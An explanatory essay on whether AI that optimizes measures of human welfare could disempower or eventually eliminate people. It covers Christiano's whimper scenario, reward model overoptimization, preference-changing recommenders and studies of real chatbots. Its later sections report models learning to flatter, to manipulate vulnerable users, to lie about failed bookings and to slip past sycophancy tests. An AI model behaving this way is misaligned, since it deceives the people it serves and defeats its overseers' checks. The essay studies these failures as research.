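# Can AI that optimizes measures of human welfare end in human extinction? The "going out with a whimper" scenario

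## What is "going out with a whimper", and does it include extinction?

"Going out with a whimper" is a scenario in which people gradually lose control of their future to AI systems, without a war, a coup or any other single disaster. The phrase in this sense comes from *What failure looks like* (2019), a short essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want). In the scenario, companies, governments and police forces hand more and more of their work to AI systems that are very good at raising measures such as profit or reported life satisfaction. These measures do rise, but after a while they stop reflecting what people wanted them to track, and by then people no longer have the means to change course.

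Christiano describes no massacre, plague or last human being in his account of the whimper, but he doesn't promise that people survive either. He focuses on who steers society and gives very little detail about how people live, or whether they go on living, once they no longer steer it.

He considers the whimper one of the two most important problems if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want.

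### Getting what you measure

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works, or build a predictive model of Bob and search for an action that gets him to vote for her. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice means helping him work out whether her winning would help bring about the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is not enough for this, because no quick result shows whether an attempt succeeded. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it should turn out well.

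Christiano gives five pairs of goals that divide along this line:

| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know about the world |
| Raising reported life satisfaction | Helping people live good lives |
| Lowering the number of reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing someone's wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

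Everything in the left-hand column is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the thing they care about. Proxies are common and mostly useful. They become a problem when someone optimizes one so hard that it no longer reflects the corresponding item in the right-hand column.

*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives an example from policing that doesn't involve advanced AI. American police departments use a system called CompStat to track crime and police activity, and its data affect officers' pay and promotion. It seems to have made cities much safer at first. Then officers began to under-report crimes to lower the crime rate, and to target people who matched the race and age of known offenders to raise their activity figures. In one year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at around 40%. Clarke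 took these figures from a podcast, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Even a 40% fall is large, though, so the reported rate exaggerated the improvement but was not worthless as a measure. Christiano's scenario begins in roughly this condition.

Institutions already tend to pursue the easily measured goals in the left-hand column. Christiano argues that machine learning makes these goals even easier to pursue relative to harder-to-measure ones, because it lets an organization try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that improve the measured result. He applies this argument to four cases.

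Profit at first measures how well companies serve customers, but companies end up making much of it by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable companies and sometimes try to use the proceeds to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have had an effect. Police forces reduce complaints and make the public feel safer, eventually by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens. Legislation comes to look as if it addresses real problems, and the easiest way to keep up that appearance is to damage people's ability to perceive the problems.

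Manipulation here means changing what a person believes, wants or does by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning. It occurs in all four cases because manipulating people can change a measure that depends on what they report, buy or vote for.

For a while, people can fix the system by improving proxies that have gone bad and forbidding the worst abuses. But as the system becomes more complex, fixing it becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, so AI systems take over that work too, again using trial and error to optimize some measurable target. Meanwhile, most people really are getting richer. Thoughtful observers disagree in good faith about whether things are going well, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that they have gone wrong.

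In this story, people lose their agency, the ability to form their own aims, judge their situation and change it by acting. Disempowerment is the loss of effective human influence over what happens, and it does not require physical harm to anyone. The philosopher Toby Ord, in an interview with Andy Fitch, offers a comparison with chimpanzees, an intelligent species that is nonetheless at the mercy of human decisions. Chimpanzees are disempowered in this sense, but they are not extinct.

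Christiano ends by describing a civilization that has spread through the stars, in which the values people hold today still have some influence, but a fairly weak one among many. The subject of his sentence about the stars is "we", which suggests that someone he counts as one of us is still alive to do the spreading. This is weak evidence, though, since "we" could include many kinds of successor.

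Part II of the essay, "going out with a bang", concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, whereas the systems in Part I keep pursuing the measurable goals that people gave them. The Part II systems behave well only as long as good behaviour brings them more influence. The scenario ends in a cascade of automation failures that leaves people facing powerful systems they cannot get rid of.

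### Bostrom's whimpers and Ord's dystopias

Both names go back to T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", where the world ends with a whimper instead of a bang. Christiano was not the first to borrow them for this purpose. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, the paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea of an existential risk, already has a class of disasters called whimpers. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He then sorted such outcomes into four kinds:

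- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, whether by accident or by design.
- In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop into something greater.
- In a shriek, a civilization of technologically enhanced "posthuman" beings does arise, but it realizes only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
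- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then drifts, gradually and irrevocably, until the things we value have vanished or survive only in traces.

Bostrom and Christiano mean somewhat different things by "bang" and "whimper". Bostrom's bang means extinction by definition, while Christiano uses the word for a sudden, highly destructive loss of control and does not say that it kills everyone. Bostrom's whimper happens to a posthuman civilization, whereas Christiano's begins with ordinary people and recognizable institutions. If those people remained as they were, comfortable and managed, the result would be closer to one of Bostrom's crunches, the category in which he places Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

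The appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper draws a distinction that helps answer the question of extinction. Bostrom imagines a future economy in which some agents, whom he calls hobbyists, spend part of their resources on things that are valuable but unproductive. They lose ground to agents who spend everything on growth. The hobbyists' share of all resources may shrink while their holdings stay intact, or their holdings may shrink until they die out. Which of these happens depends, according to Bostrom, on whether property rights hold nearly perfectly. Applied to people, the first outcome matches Christiano's closing picture and the second is extinction. As a weak force among many, people would have a small share of resources, but a small share of an enormous total is enough to survive on.

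In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) replaced the four poetic names with plainer ones. "Human extinction" means that humanity ends before reaching technological maturity, which is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible. In "permanent stagnation", humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In "flawed realization", it reaches maturity in a way that is dismal and can't be fixed. In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity in a good state, but later developments permanently ruin its prospects.

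In that paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, and explicitly not the species *Homo sapiens*. A world in which machine minds had replaced every human being might therefore not count as human extinction in his classification. It does count here, unless some of those minds are human descendants, because the question is what happens to people. Extinction here means the death of the last human being, with no human descendants. An existential catastrophe is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and extinction is one form of it.

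The easiest split to use comes from Ord (2020), who sorts existential catastrophes in *The precipice* by the kind of future that humanity can no longer escape: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world whose civilization is intact but terrible and has little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). In a conversation with Fitch, he illustrated the second with survivors who forage forever in a ruined environment, and the third with a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

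Christiano's scenario involves little or no coercion, unlike Ord's "world in chains", but Ord also describes other kinds of dystopia. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, summarizes the kinds by whether none, some or most of the inhabitants want the arrangement. The world in chains is the middle kind. An undesired dystopia persists because anyone who leaves it on their own ends up worse off. Christiano's scenario has some of this, since he expects states that slow AI down to fall behind economically and militarily. A desired dystopia persists because the inhabitants like it, and a population whose satisfaction the machines are maximizing would probably end up in one.

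The whimper scenario, as Christiano describes it, belongs with the flawed realizations and the dystopias, if it is a catastrophe at all. Bostrom points out that extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, whereas calling a future flawed takes a value judgment. Two people could agree on every detail of a rich, healthy, steered society, including that people still lived in it, and disagree about whether it was a disaster.

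One can argue that a permanent dystopia is nearly as bad as extinction, because both destroy the same future. Bostrom, who calls his classes of existential risk comparably serious, quotes Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger gap between peace and the 99% war. Parfit put it between the two wars, because only the second cuts off a history that might have run for another billion years. But the argument depends heavily on the dystopia being permanent. If it only seems permanent, survivors who have lost control might one day regain some of it.

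### Clarke's four endings

Sam Clarke wrote his post during a summer research fellowship, after about 70 hours of work, because he found Part I more confusing than Part II. His first observation is the one that matters most here. Part I does not envisage AI systems directly causing human extinction. For the scenario to be an existential risk in its own right, then, it has to end in lock-in, a state of affairs that people can no longer reverse. Most of Clarke's post is about how that might come about. Near the end he asks how bad the resulting world would be, and lists four possibilities:

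1. It is much worse than today's world. People become vastly less powerful than the AI systems and slowly go extinct, much as insects go extinct now.
2. It is worse than today's. Medicine has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom or understanding and spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual realities.
3. It is better than today's. People keep some influence, their values are one force among many, and they can use perhaps 1% of the resources that a spacefaring civilization could reach.
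4. It is much better than today's. People corrected the proxies along the way, the proxies ended up capturing much of what matters, and AI systems help people lead fairly worthwhile lives, though much of what was possible goes unused.

Clarke thinks Christiano had something like the third in mind. He does not see why it should be the most likely, and he gives no probabilities for any of them.

The list includes extinction, but only as a comparison. Insects die out largely because people take over or poison their habitats for reasons that have nothing to do with insects, not because something has satisfied them too well. If the first ending follows that model, humans would die out because of competition for resources, and the manipulation in Part I would matter mainly because it would stop people from objecting in time.

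Donald Hobson thought the list too gentle. In a comment under Clarke's post, he argued that almost any easily measured goal, pursued hard enough, leads to a world with no place for people, though he allowed that people might be around for decades first. He saw no sharp line between a law-enforcement system that funds education and one that rewires brains to produce perfectly law-abiding puppets. He wrote that human existence is a very specific state of the world and lasts only if some AI system is aiming at it. His argument depends on the assumption that the systems push their goals without limit, which Christiano does not commit to in his essay.

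### From losing control to dying out

Powerlessness alone does not kill people. For the whimper to end in extinction, deaths would have to exceed births everywhere until nobody is left. That might happen in four ways.

The most direct route to extinction is that the AI systems remove or replace people. A system might reach its target more easily without the people the target was about, or with substitutes that score better. Christiano also thinks that the world of Part I can turn into that of Part II, in which case influence-seeking systems might remove people.

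Another route to extinction is that people stop taking care of themselves. The extreme version is wireheading, stimulating a person's reward or pleasure directly instead of supplying what it normally signals. Christiano does not mention it, but it is an obvious way for a system to raise reported satisfaction. A person in that state might stop eating, or might be well cared for.

People might also stop having children. In 2002, Bostrom considered both a gradual loss of fertility and a collective decision not to reproduce, but left them off his list of bangs because he thought they were too unlikely to end the species. He was not considering a population cared for by systems that optimize its contentment. In Clarke's second ending, however, people do not age, so they could survive for a very long time without births.

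The last route is dependence on AI. People who rely on AI systems for food, medicine and power might not survive if that support failed, and even if it continued, competition for land and energy might crowd them out. Clarke notes that the whimper could also be a risk factor rather than the direct cause of extinction, making some other catastrophe more likely or harder to survive. His example is a health-advice system that responds to a pandemic by minimizing short-term deaths. It recommends a complete lockdown, which causes more deaths later through damage to mental health and the economy that its objective did not include.

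## How does optimizing a measure of welfare turn into changing the person measured?

Some of these routes to extinction work only if people change first. Healthy people keep eating, and people who want children keep having them, unless something changes what they want or can do. A system that optimizes a measure of welfare could cause such changes without aiming to kill anyone, because a score based on people's own reports can be raised by changing the people as well as by improving their lives.

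There are three ways to raise a welfare score, and someone who sees only the score can't tell which was used. The first is to improve the person's life. The second is to change the person so that they rate the same life higher: they come to believe that things are going well, want less, lower their standards, or feel better for no particular reason. Wireheading is the extreme case of this. The third is to change the measurement by asking at a better moment, rewording the question or altering the recorded answer. An AI system that alters the record is tampering with its own reward signal, which is different from wireheading a person.

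### A mood rating from 0 to 10

Suppose an AI assistant's reward depends only on how its user, Nadia, rates her week from 0 to 10 every Sunday. She currently gives it a 5. The figures below for the assistant's effort are invented.

Improving Nadia's life gets harder with each point. The first extra point takes 2 units, because a billing dispute is keeping her awake and the assistant can settle it. Each further point takes twice as many units as the one before, because the remaining problems are her job and her marriage. To change Nadia instead, the assistant first uses 9 units to learn what influences her. After that, it can add each point with only 1 unit by keeping upsetting news away from her, praising her, and reminding her of a colleague who is worse off. Moving the question to Friday evening takes 3 units and adds one point, but only once.

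| Points gained | Cost of improving her life only | Cost of changing Nadia only | Cheapest way overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Improve her life (2) |
| 2 | 6 | 11 | Improve her life by one point and move the question (5) |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | Improve her life by two points and move the question (9) |
| 4 | 30 | 13 | Change Nadia (13) |
| 5 | 62 | 14 | Change Nadia (14) |

For the first three points, the assistant mostly helps. At four points it switches to changing Nadia. It also drops the help that would have taken few units, because once it has spent the 9 units, gaining another point by changing her takes only 1 more, which is less than settling the billing dispute would take. The ratings would rise steadily, with no sign of the switch.

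The switch comes earlier if the assistant has many users and can apply what it learns about one of them to the rest. With ten users, the fixed effort falls to 0.9 units per user, and changing the person then takes the least effort even for the first point. Nobody has to plan this, because trial and error is enough to find the low-effort methods, as in Christiano's examples.

The result in this example depends mostly on two assumptions, that problems get harder as the easy ones disappear and that knowledge about influencing people is reusable. Both seem plausible, but if people were very hard to influence and their problems were easy to solve, the assistant would keep helping all the way to 10.

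Changing the person isn't always bad. If Nadia says 5 because she is depressed and judges herself too harshly, a good therapist would change her too, and most people would count that as improving her life.

### How hard can a system push a proxy?

Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models of the time in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Its predictions are a proxy for what people actually prefer.

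Collecting enough human judgments to check the proxy would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimized answers against those smaller models, and measured how the true score changed.

Their simplest optimization method was best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization.

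They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this moves a system from its starting point. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimized system is to give an answer than the starting model was, averaged over the optimized system's answers. It is zero if the two behave identically. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and for best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

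Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that the true reward, counted from the starting model's level, followed this formula:

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

Here, a is the rate at which optimization initially raises the true reward, and b is how strongly it lowers that reward later. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5, and beyond d = 10 the optimized system is worse than the unoptimized one.

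| d | Number of answers to choose from (n) | True reward, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | about 150 | 1.6 |
| 3.2 | about 60,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

The example in the table also goes beyond the evidence. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. That test reached only a d of about 3.2. In their experiments the true score rose and then fell, and b was larger for smaller reward models. Reinforcement learning, in which the system gradually adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, gave a slightly different curve, d(a − b·log d), and needed much more divergence both to improve and to get worse.

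Gao and colleagues think that two kinds of error shape these curves. In the first, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so picking the highest score partly picks lucky noise. If the noise and the true value follow bell curves of equal width, only half of the apparent gain is real. Ordinary noise of this kind therefore shrinks the gain but can't make the true reward fall.

For that to happen, something else has to go wrong. Most likely, optimization leads the system into cases where the proxy no longer works. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep favouring length even when it no longer helps. A mood rating could fail in the same way. It may measure welfare well enough in ordinary lives but very poorly in a life that a machine has designed around the rating.

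Later work supports parts of this account. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to judge quality.

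Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much the amount of preference data matters. They proved, in a simplified model, that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Optimizing beyond what the data can support brings no more gain and risks a loss.

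They then trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, and the best true score at each size followed the predicted curve closely. The curve is very flat because five hundred times as much data raises the square root of the logarithm by only about 40%. If the same holds for human welfare, which nobody has tested, asking people many more questions would be a slow way to make a proxy safe to optimize.

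In all these experiments, a model with fixed standards stood in for people. The optimized answers could exploit mistakes in the proxy, but they couldn't change the standards they were judged by. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves don't account for any gap between the labels people give and what they intend, or for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. So the formula is good evidence that hard optimization can make a useful proxy harmful, but it doesn't show how easily a system can change Nadia.

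### What happens to whatever the score leaves out?

Even a proxy that contains no mistakes can do harm if it leaves things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. Every attribute has a lowest possible value and uses some of a limited supply of resources. A robot receives a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps raising the proxy as far as it can.

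If this process settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state. The robot could lower that attribute slightly without affecting the proxy and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers include only those two in the proxy.

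If the minimum for each attribute is zero, the robot ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for the other two, a total of about 14. Giving each attribute 5 would have produced a total of 20. In the simulation by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, total utility rises at first and then drops below its starting level.

In Nadia's case, the proxy includes her mood but omits her understanding of her situation and her power to change it. By the logic of the proof, the assistant will replace an hour she spends reading about a threat to her job with something more pleasant, because that improves her mood.

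However, the proof holds only if every reduction in an omitted attribute frees something useful, but real attributes often support each other. Nadia will probably report a worse mood if she falls ill, so the assistant has some reason to protect her health even though nobody told it to. That reason lasts until the assistant finds a way to keep the score high while she is ill. Whether it also has reason to keep her alive depends on the proxy.

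Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved a stronger result, that optimizing an incomplete proxy can lower the person's utility below any given level. The result requires a condition called compactness. Roughly, for any level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good must not extend without limit in any direction. This prevents endless gains in one attribute from making up for endless losses in another.

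In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) accepts the basic proof but argues that compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak. Harm is certain only if the minimum values are also low enough. Neth imagines a world with two good things, happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y.

A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If the world started with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, although a balanced world would have reached about 6.6. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why utility falls in one and rises in the other.

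Compactness is also too strong an assumption. It excludes any utility function with a lower limit, meaning any view on which things can get only so bad. Neth points out that proxies can obviously fail under such views too.

He proposes two replacements. Under Minimal Balance, the best achievable world always has at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy never produces the best world. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every achievable world where it is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing would.

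Actual Balance is the more useful condition for judging the whimper scenario. If the omitted feature is human agency, the condition means that no amount of contentment could make up for losing agency altogether. Many people would agree, but someone who thinks only felt satisfaction matters would not, and Neth's argument gives that person no reason to object to a managed and contented population.

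Even if we accept the condition, the argument concerns only where optimization ends up in the long run. It leaves open how long that takes and whether people will stop the process first. Neth's most practical suggestion, which he calls "chill optimization", is to optimize the best proxy available and stop when things start getting worse. This depends on people noticing that things are getting worse, which they might not be able to do if the system has been influencing their judgment.

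### Which version of a person should an AI satisfy?

Everything so far assumes that what people want doesn't change while the system works. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) drops this assumption. It models a person as being in a "cognitive state" at each moment, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions, and those actions can move the person from one state to another.

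One of their examples is Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can show him one or do nothing. He scores the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores zero. Showing Bob a theory at every step then totals zero over two steps, 100 over three, and 5,000 over a year of weekly steps. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead.

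The measurement is accurate here, since Bob really does like what he gets. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over time implicitly have this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

Judging everything by what Bob wanted at the start works if he starts out hating conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system has to keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would have grown out of them. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" and describe a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then keeps encouraging those patterns.

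Limiting the system's planning horizon to the next step helps in Bob's case, because the system would then never incur the initial −100. But shorter horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

The paper compares eight ways of defining what an aligned system should do when preferences change. Each one either rewards the system for influence that seems clearly undesirable or is so cautious that in many settings the best action is to do nothing.

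Bob's scores alone can't show which influence is acceptable. If the assistant pushed him toward exercise instead of conspiracy theories, and he hated his first week at the gym but loved every week after it, his scores would be the same. Yet many people would want the assistant to push him toward exercise. Distinguishing the two cases requires a view about which changes are good for Bob or which methods of changing him are legitimate.

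This matters for the whimper because it shows how people could end up in a desired dystopia that they would have rejected at the outset. As their preferences changed, they would approve of each step, or come to approve of it soon afterwards. Carroll and colleagues establish that sincere approval at the end is poor evidence that the system served the person as they were at the start. They don't show that people will end up in such a dystopia. Their examples use invented scores and only a few possible states of mind, and it would take experiments to find out how far AI systems can change what people want.

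### Can an honest, well-meaning AI still deplete agency?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people would lose agency even to AI systems that are truthful, don't seek power and understand perfectly what their users want. If they are right, solving intent alignment would not be enough to prevent the "whimper" scenario.

Their argument is roughly that an intent-aligned system chooses the action it expects a person to evaluate most highly, given that person's goals. But the system's actions also affect the person's goals and evaluations. Complicated people with many open options are hard to satisfy and predict. Over time, it becomes easier to simplify what people want than to solve their increasingly complex problems, so the system drifts towards simplifying their wants.

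People might not notice that they are being changed. Psychologists distinguish the sense of agency, which is the feeling of being in control, from actually being in control. On one common theory, the feeling arises when the brain's prediction of what an action will do matches what happens. This helps you tell whether you or someone else moved your arm, but it is much less useful for telling where a goal came from. A person could therefore go on feeling in control while the range of things they might seriously choose gets smaller.

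Mitelut and colleagues illustrated this with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options that are equally good on average. In one simulation, the value the person places on each option drifts at random, and after 10,000 steps the person still chooses all four with similar frequency. The researchers then added an AI that recommends whichever option it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation raises the value the person places on that option by 1/200 the size of the random influences. Over the same number of steps, one option crowded out the others, while the person's total reward rose.

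A nudge this small can matter because it always favours the same option. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so 10,000 of them typically add up to about 100 times the size of one push. The nudges don't cancel, so 10,000 of them, each 1/200 the size of a push, add up to 50 times the size of one push, which is comparable to the total from the random pushes.

The simulation is weak evidence about real AI systems, though. Mitelut and colleagues assume that recommending an option makes people value it more, and they use the simulation to work out what follows. It can't show that the assumption is true, or that nothing in real life counteracts the effect. People get bored, friends disagree with them, and rival companies recommend other things. The paper presents agency loss as a necessary result of this kind of optimization, but neither the simulation nor the equations support a claim that strong.

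A bigger problem is that Mitelut and colleagues treat an intent-aligned system as one that maximizes the approval it expects from a person, while Christiano's intent-aligned system tries to do what its user wants. Suppose Nadia would be horrified to learn that her assistant was simplifying her goals so as to please her more easily. If the assistant knows this and carries on, it isn't trying to do what she wants, even though it does well on an approval score. On this reading, the argument is good against systems that maximize approval but much weaker against systems that are intent-aligned in Christiano's sense.

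Mitelut and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They think it is unsafe to assume that a person's wishes already imply protecting their agency, and one version of their argument survives the objection. Nadia may have no wishes about the slow side effects of thousands of good recommendations. Each one could be honest and she could be glad of it, yet she could still end up with fewer things she is able or inclined to do. The assistant would have no motive to weaken her and might not know it was doing so. I find this version plausible, but it makes depletion a side effect that a more far-sighted assistant might notice and mention, rather than a strategy that every such assistant would adopt.

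Their remedy is to give AI systems a separate objective that penalizes any action that reduces the number or value of the goals a person could go on to pursue. In the simulation, a hard limit on how far the AI could lower the value of an option kept all four options in use. Outside a simulation, someone would have to measure agency, and any such measure would be another proxy that leaves things out. For example, a system could preserve many options that Nadia never seriously considers. Mitelut and colleagues suggest starting from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, an existing list that people wrote for other purposes. They also think AI systems would have to do much of the evaluating, because people can't foresee the effects. People would then depend on AI to judge whether they rely on it too much.

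Mitelut and colleagues say that a loss of control would leave people vulnerable to any harm, including extinction, but they accept that persuasion can't easily overwrite hunger or the need for sleep. They describe in most detail a future they call the "domestication" of humans, in which people have given up most of their control over the world and get, at best, subsistence in return. They count this as an existential risk even though the people in it survive.

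## Do today's AI systems manipulate people or weaken their abilities?

Researchers have tested working chatbots, often with real users, to see whether AI systems change people in order to please them. Some studies record how a model behaves, such as how often it agrees with a user who is wrong, while others measure the effects on people. Evidence about a model's behaviour does not by itself show harm, because a user may ignore its flattery.

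### What happens when a model trains on users' approval?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report the most direct experiment on training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played all the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to write more answers like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

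Within only a few rounds of training, the model learned different behaviors in different settings. As a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage users who said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on the trip. It told users who were unsure about trying something harmful less about the drawbacks, because the simulation made users who went ahead enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards. On political questions, it agreed with whatever the user seemed to believe, however extreme.

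Most real people would probably rate a therapy chatbot poorly for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding bad advice. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible answers. It recognized them from background details that made them seem gullible or too reliant on the chatbot. The targeting also appeared when the details included no such signs.

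The model made the same kind of switch as Nadia's assistant, but only for one group of users, so a typical user would have noticed nothing. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) did not detect the switch either. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same on these tests as the model it started from.

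Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. First, they mixed conventional safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harmful therapy advice but raised the model's scores on the standard tests, so the scores overstated how much safer it had become. Second, they used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This generally worked better, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

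The experiment shows that if a small group of users rewards bad behaviour, a model trained on ratings can learn to find them. It doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers built their simulated users to do so. The effect also appeared in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which is still small by current standards.

A milder case affected real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had made several changes, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which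 had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests had looked good and people in a small trial had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

This account fits the theory well, since a score based on approval went up while the model got worse. But the company made several changes at once, so it is hard to say how much the ratings contributed. The account also comes from the company that made the mistake, and it doesn't measure how the model affected its users.

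Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested a more recent system, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team selected 360 prompts that tend to lead an AI to take over the user's judgment, for example by telling them what is right instead of helping them decide. They then used best-of-n sampling: they generated 32 answers to each prompt and chose among them using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

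Having the reward model pick from more answers made almost no difference to how often the winning answer replaced the user's judgment. The simulated ratings in 2024 had pushed the system towards disempowering people, but this reward model pushed it neither towards that nor away from it. The researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the result gives little evidence about ordinary conversations.

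### How often do assistants take over people's judgment?

Sharma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person believes false things about reality, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to lead to one of these outcomes, and looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as expressions of regret.

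| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user relies on the AI for moral judgments in general | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

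About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, and moderate cases were more common. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up around 40% of all use.

The cases are worrying. Some users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement, then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. Others sent romantic or family messages that Claude had written for them and regretted it at once, in some cases because the words didn't feel like their own. But Claude seldom made up the false beliefs. Far more often, a user asked Claude to confirm a suspicion, Claude did, and the user built on the answer. These users seem more like participants in a feedback loop than passive victims,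 and people can get into similar loops with friends or on online forums.

The users' ratings are the most relevant result for the whimper scenario. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average for conversations in which users showed signs of having acted against their values, often because they already regretted it. Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm, but not when they don't notice it, and in those cases they may even give higher ones.

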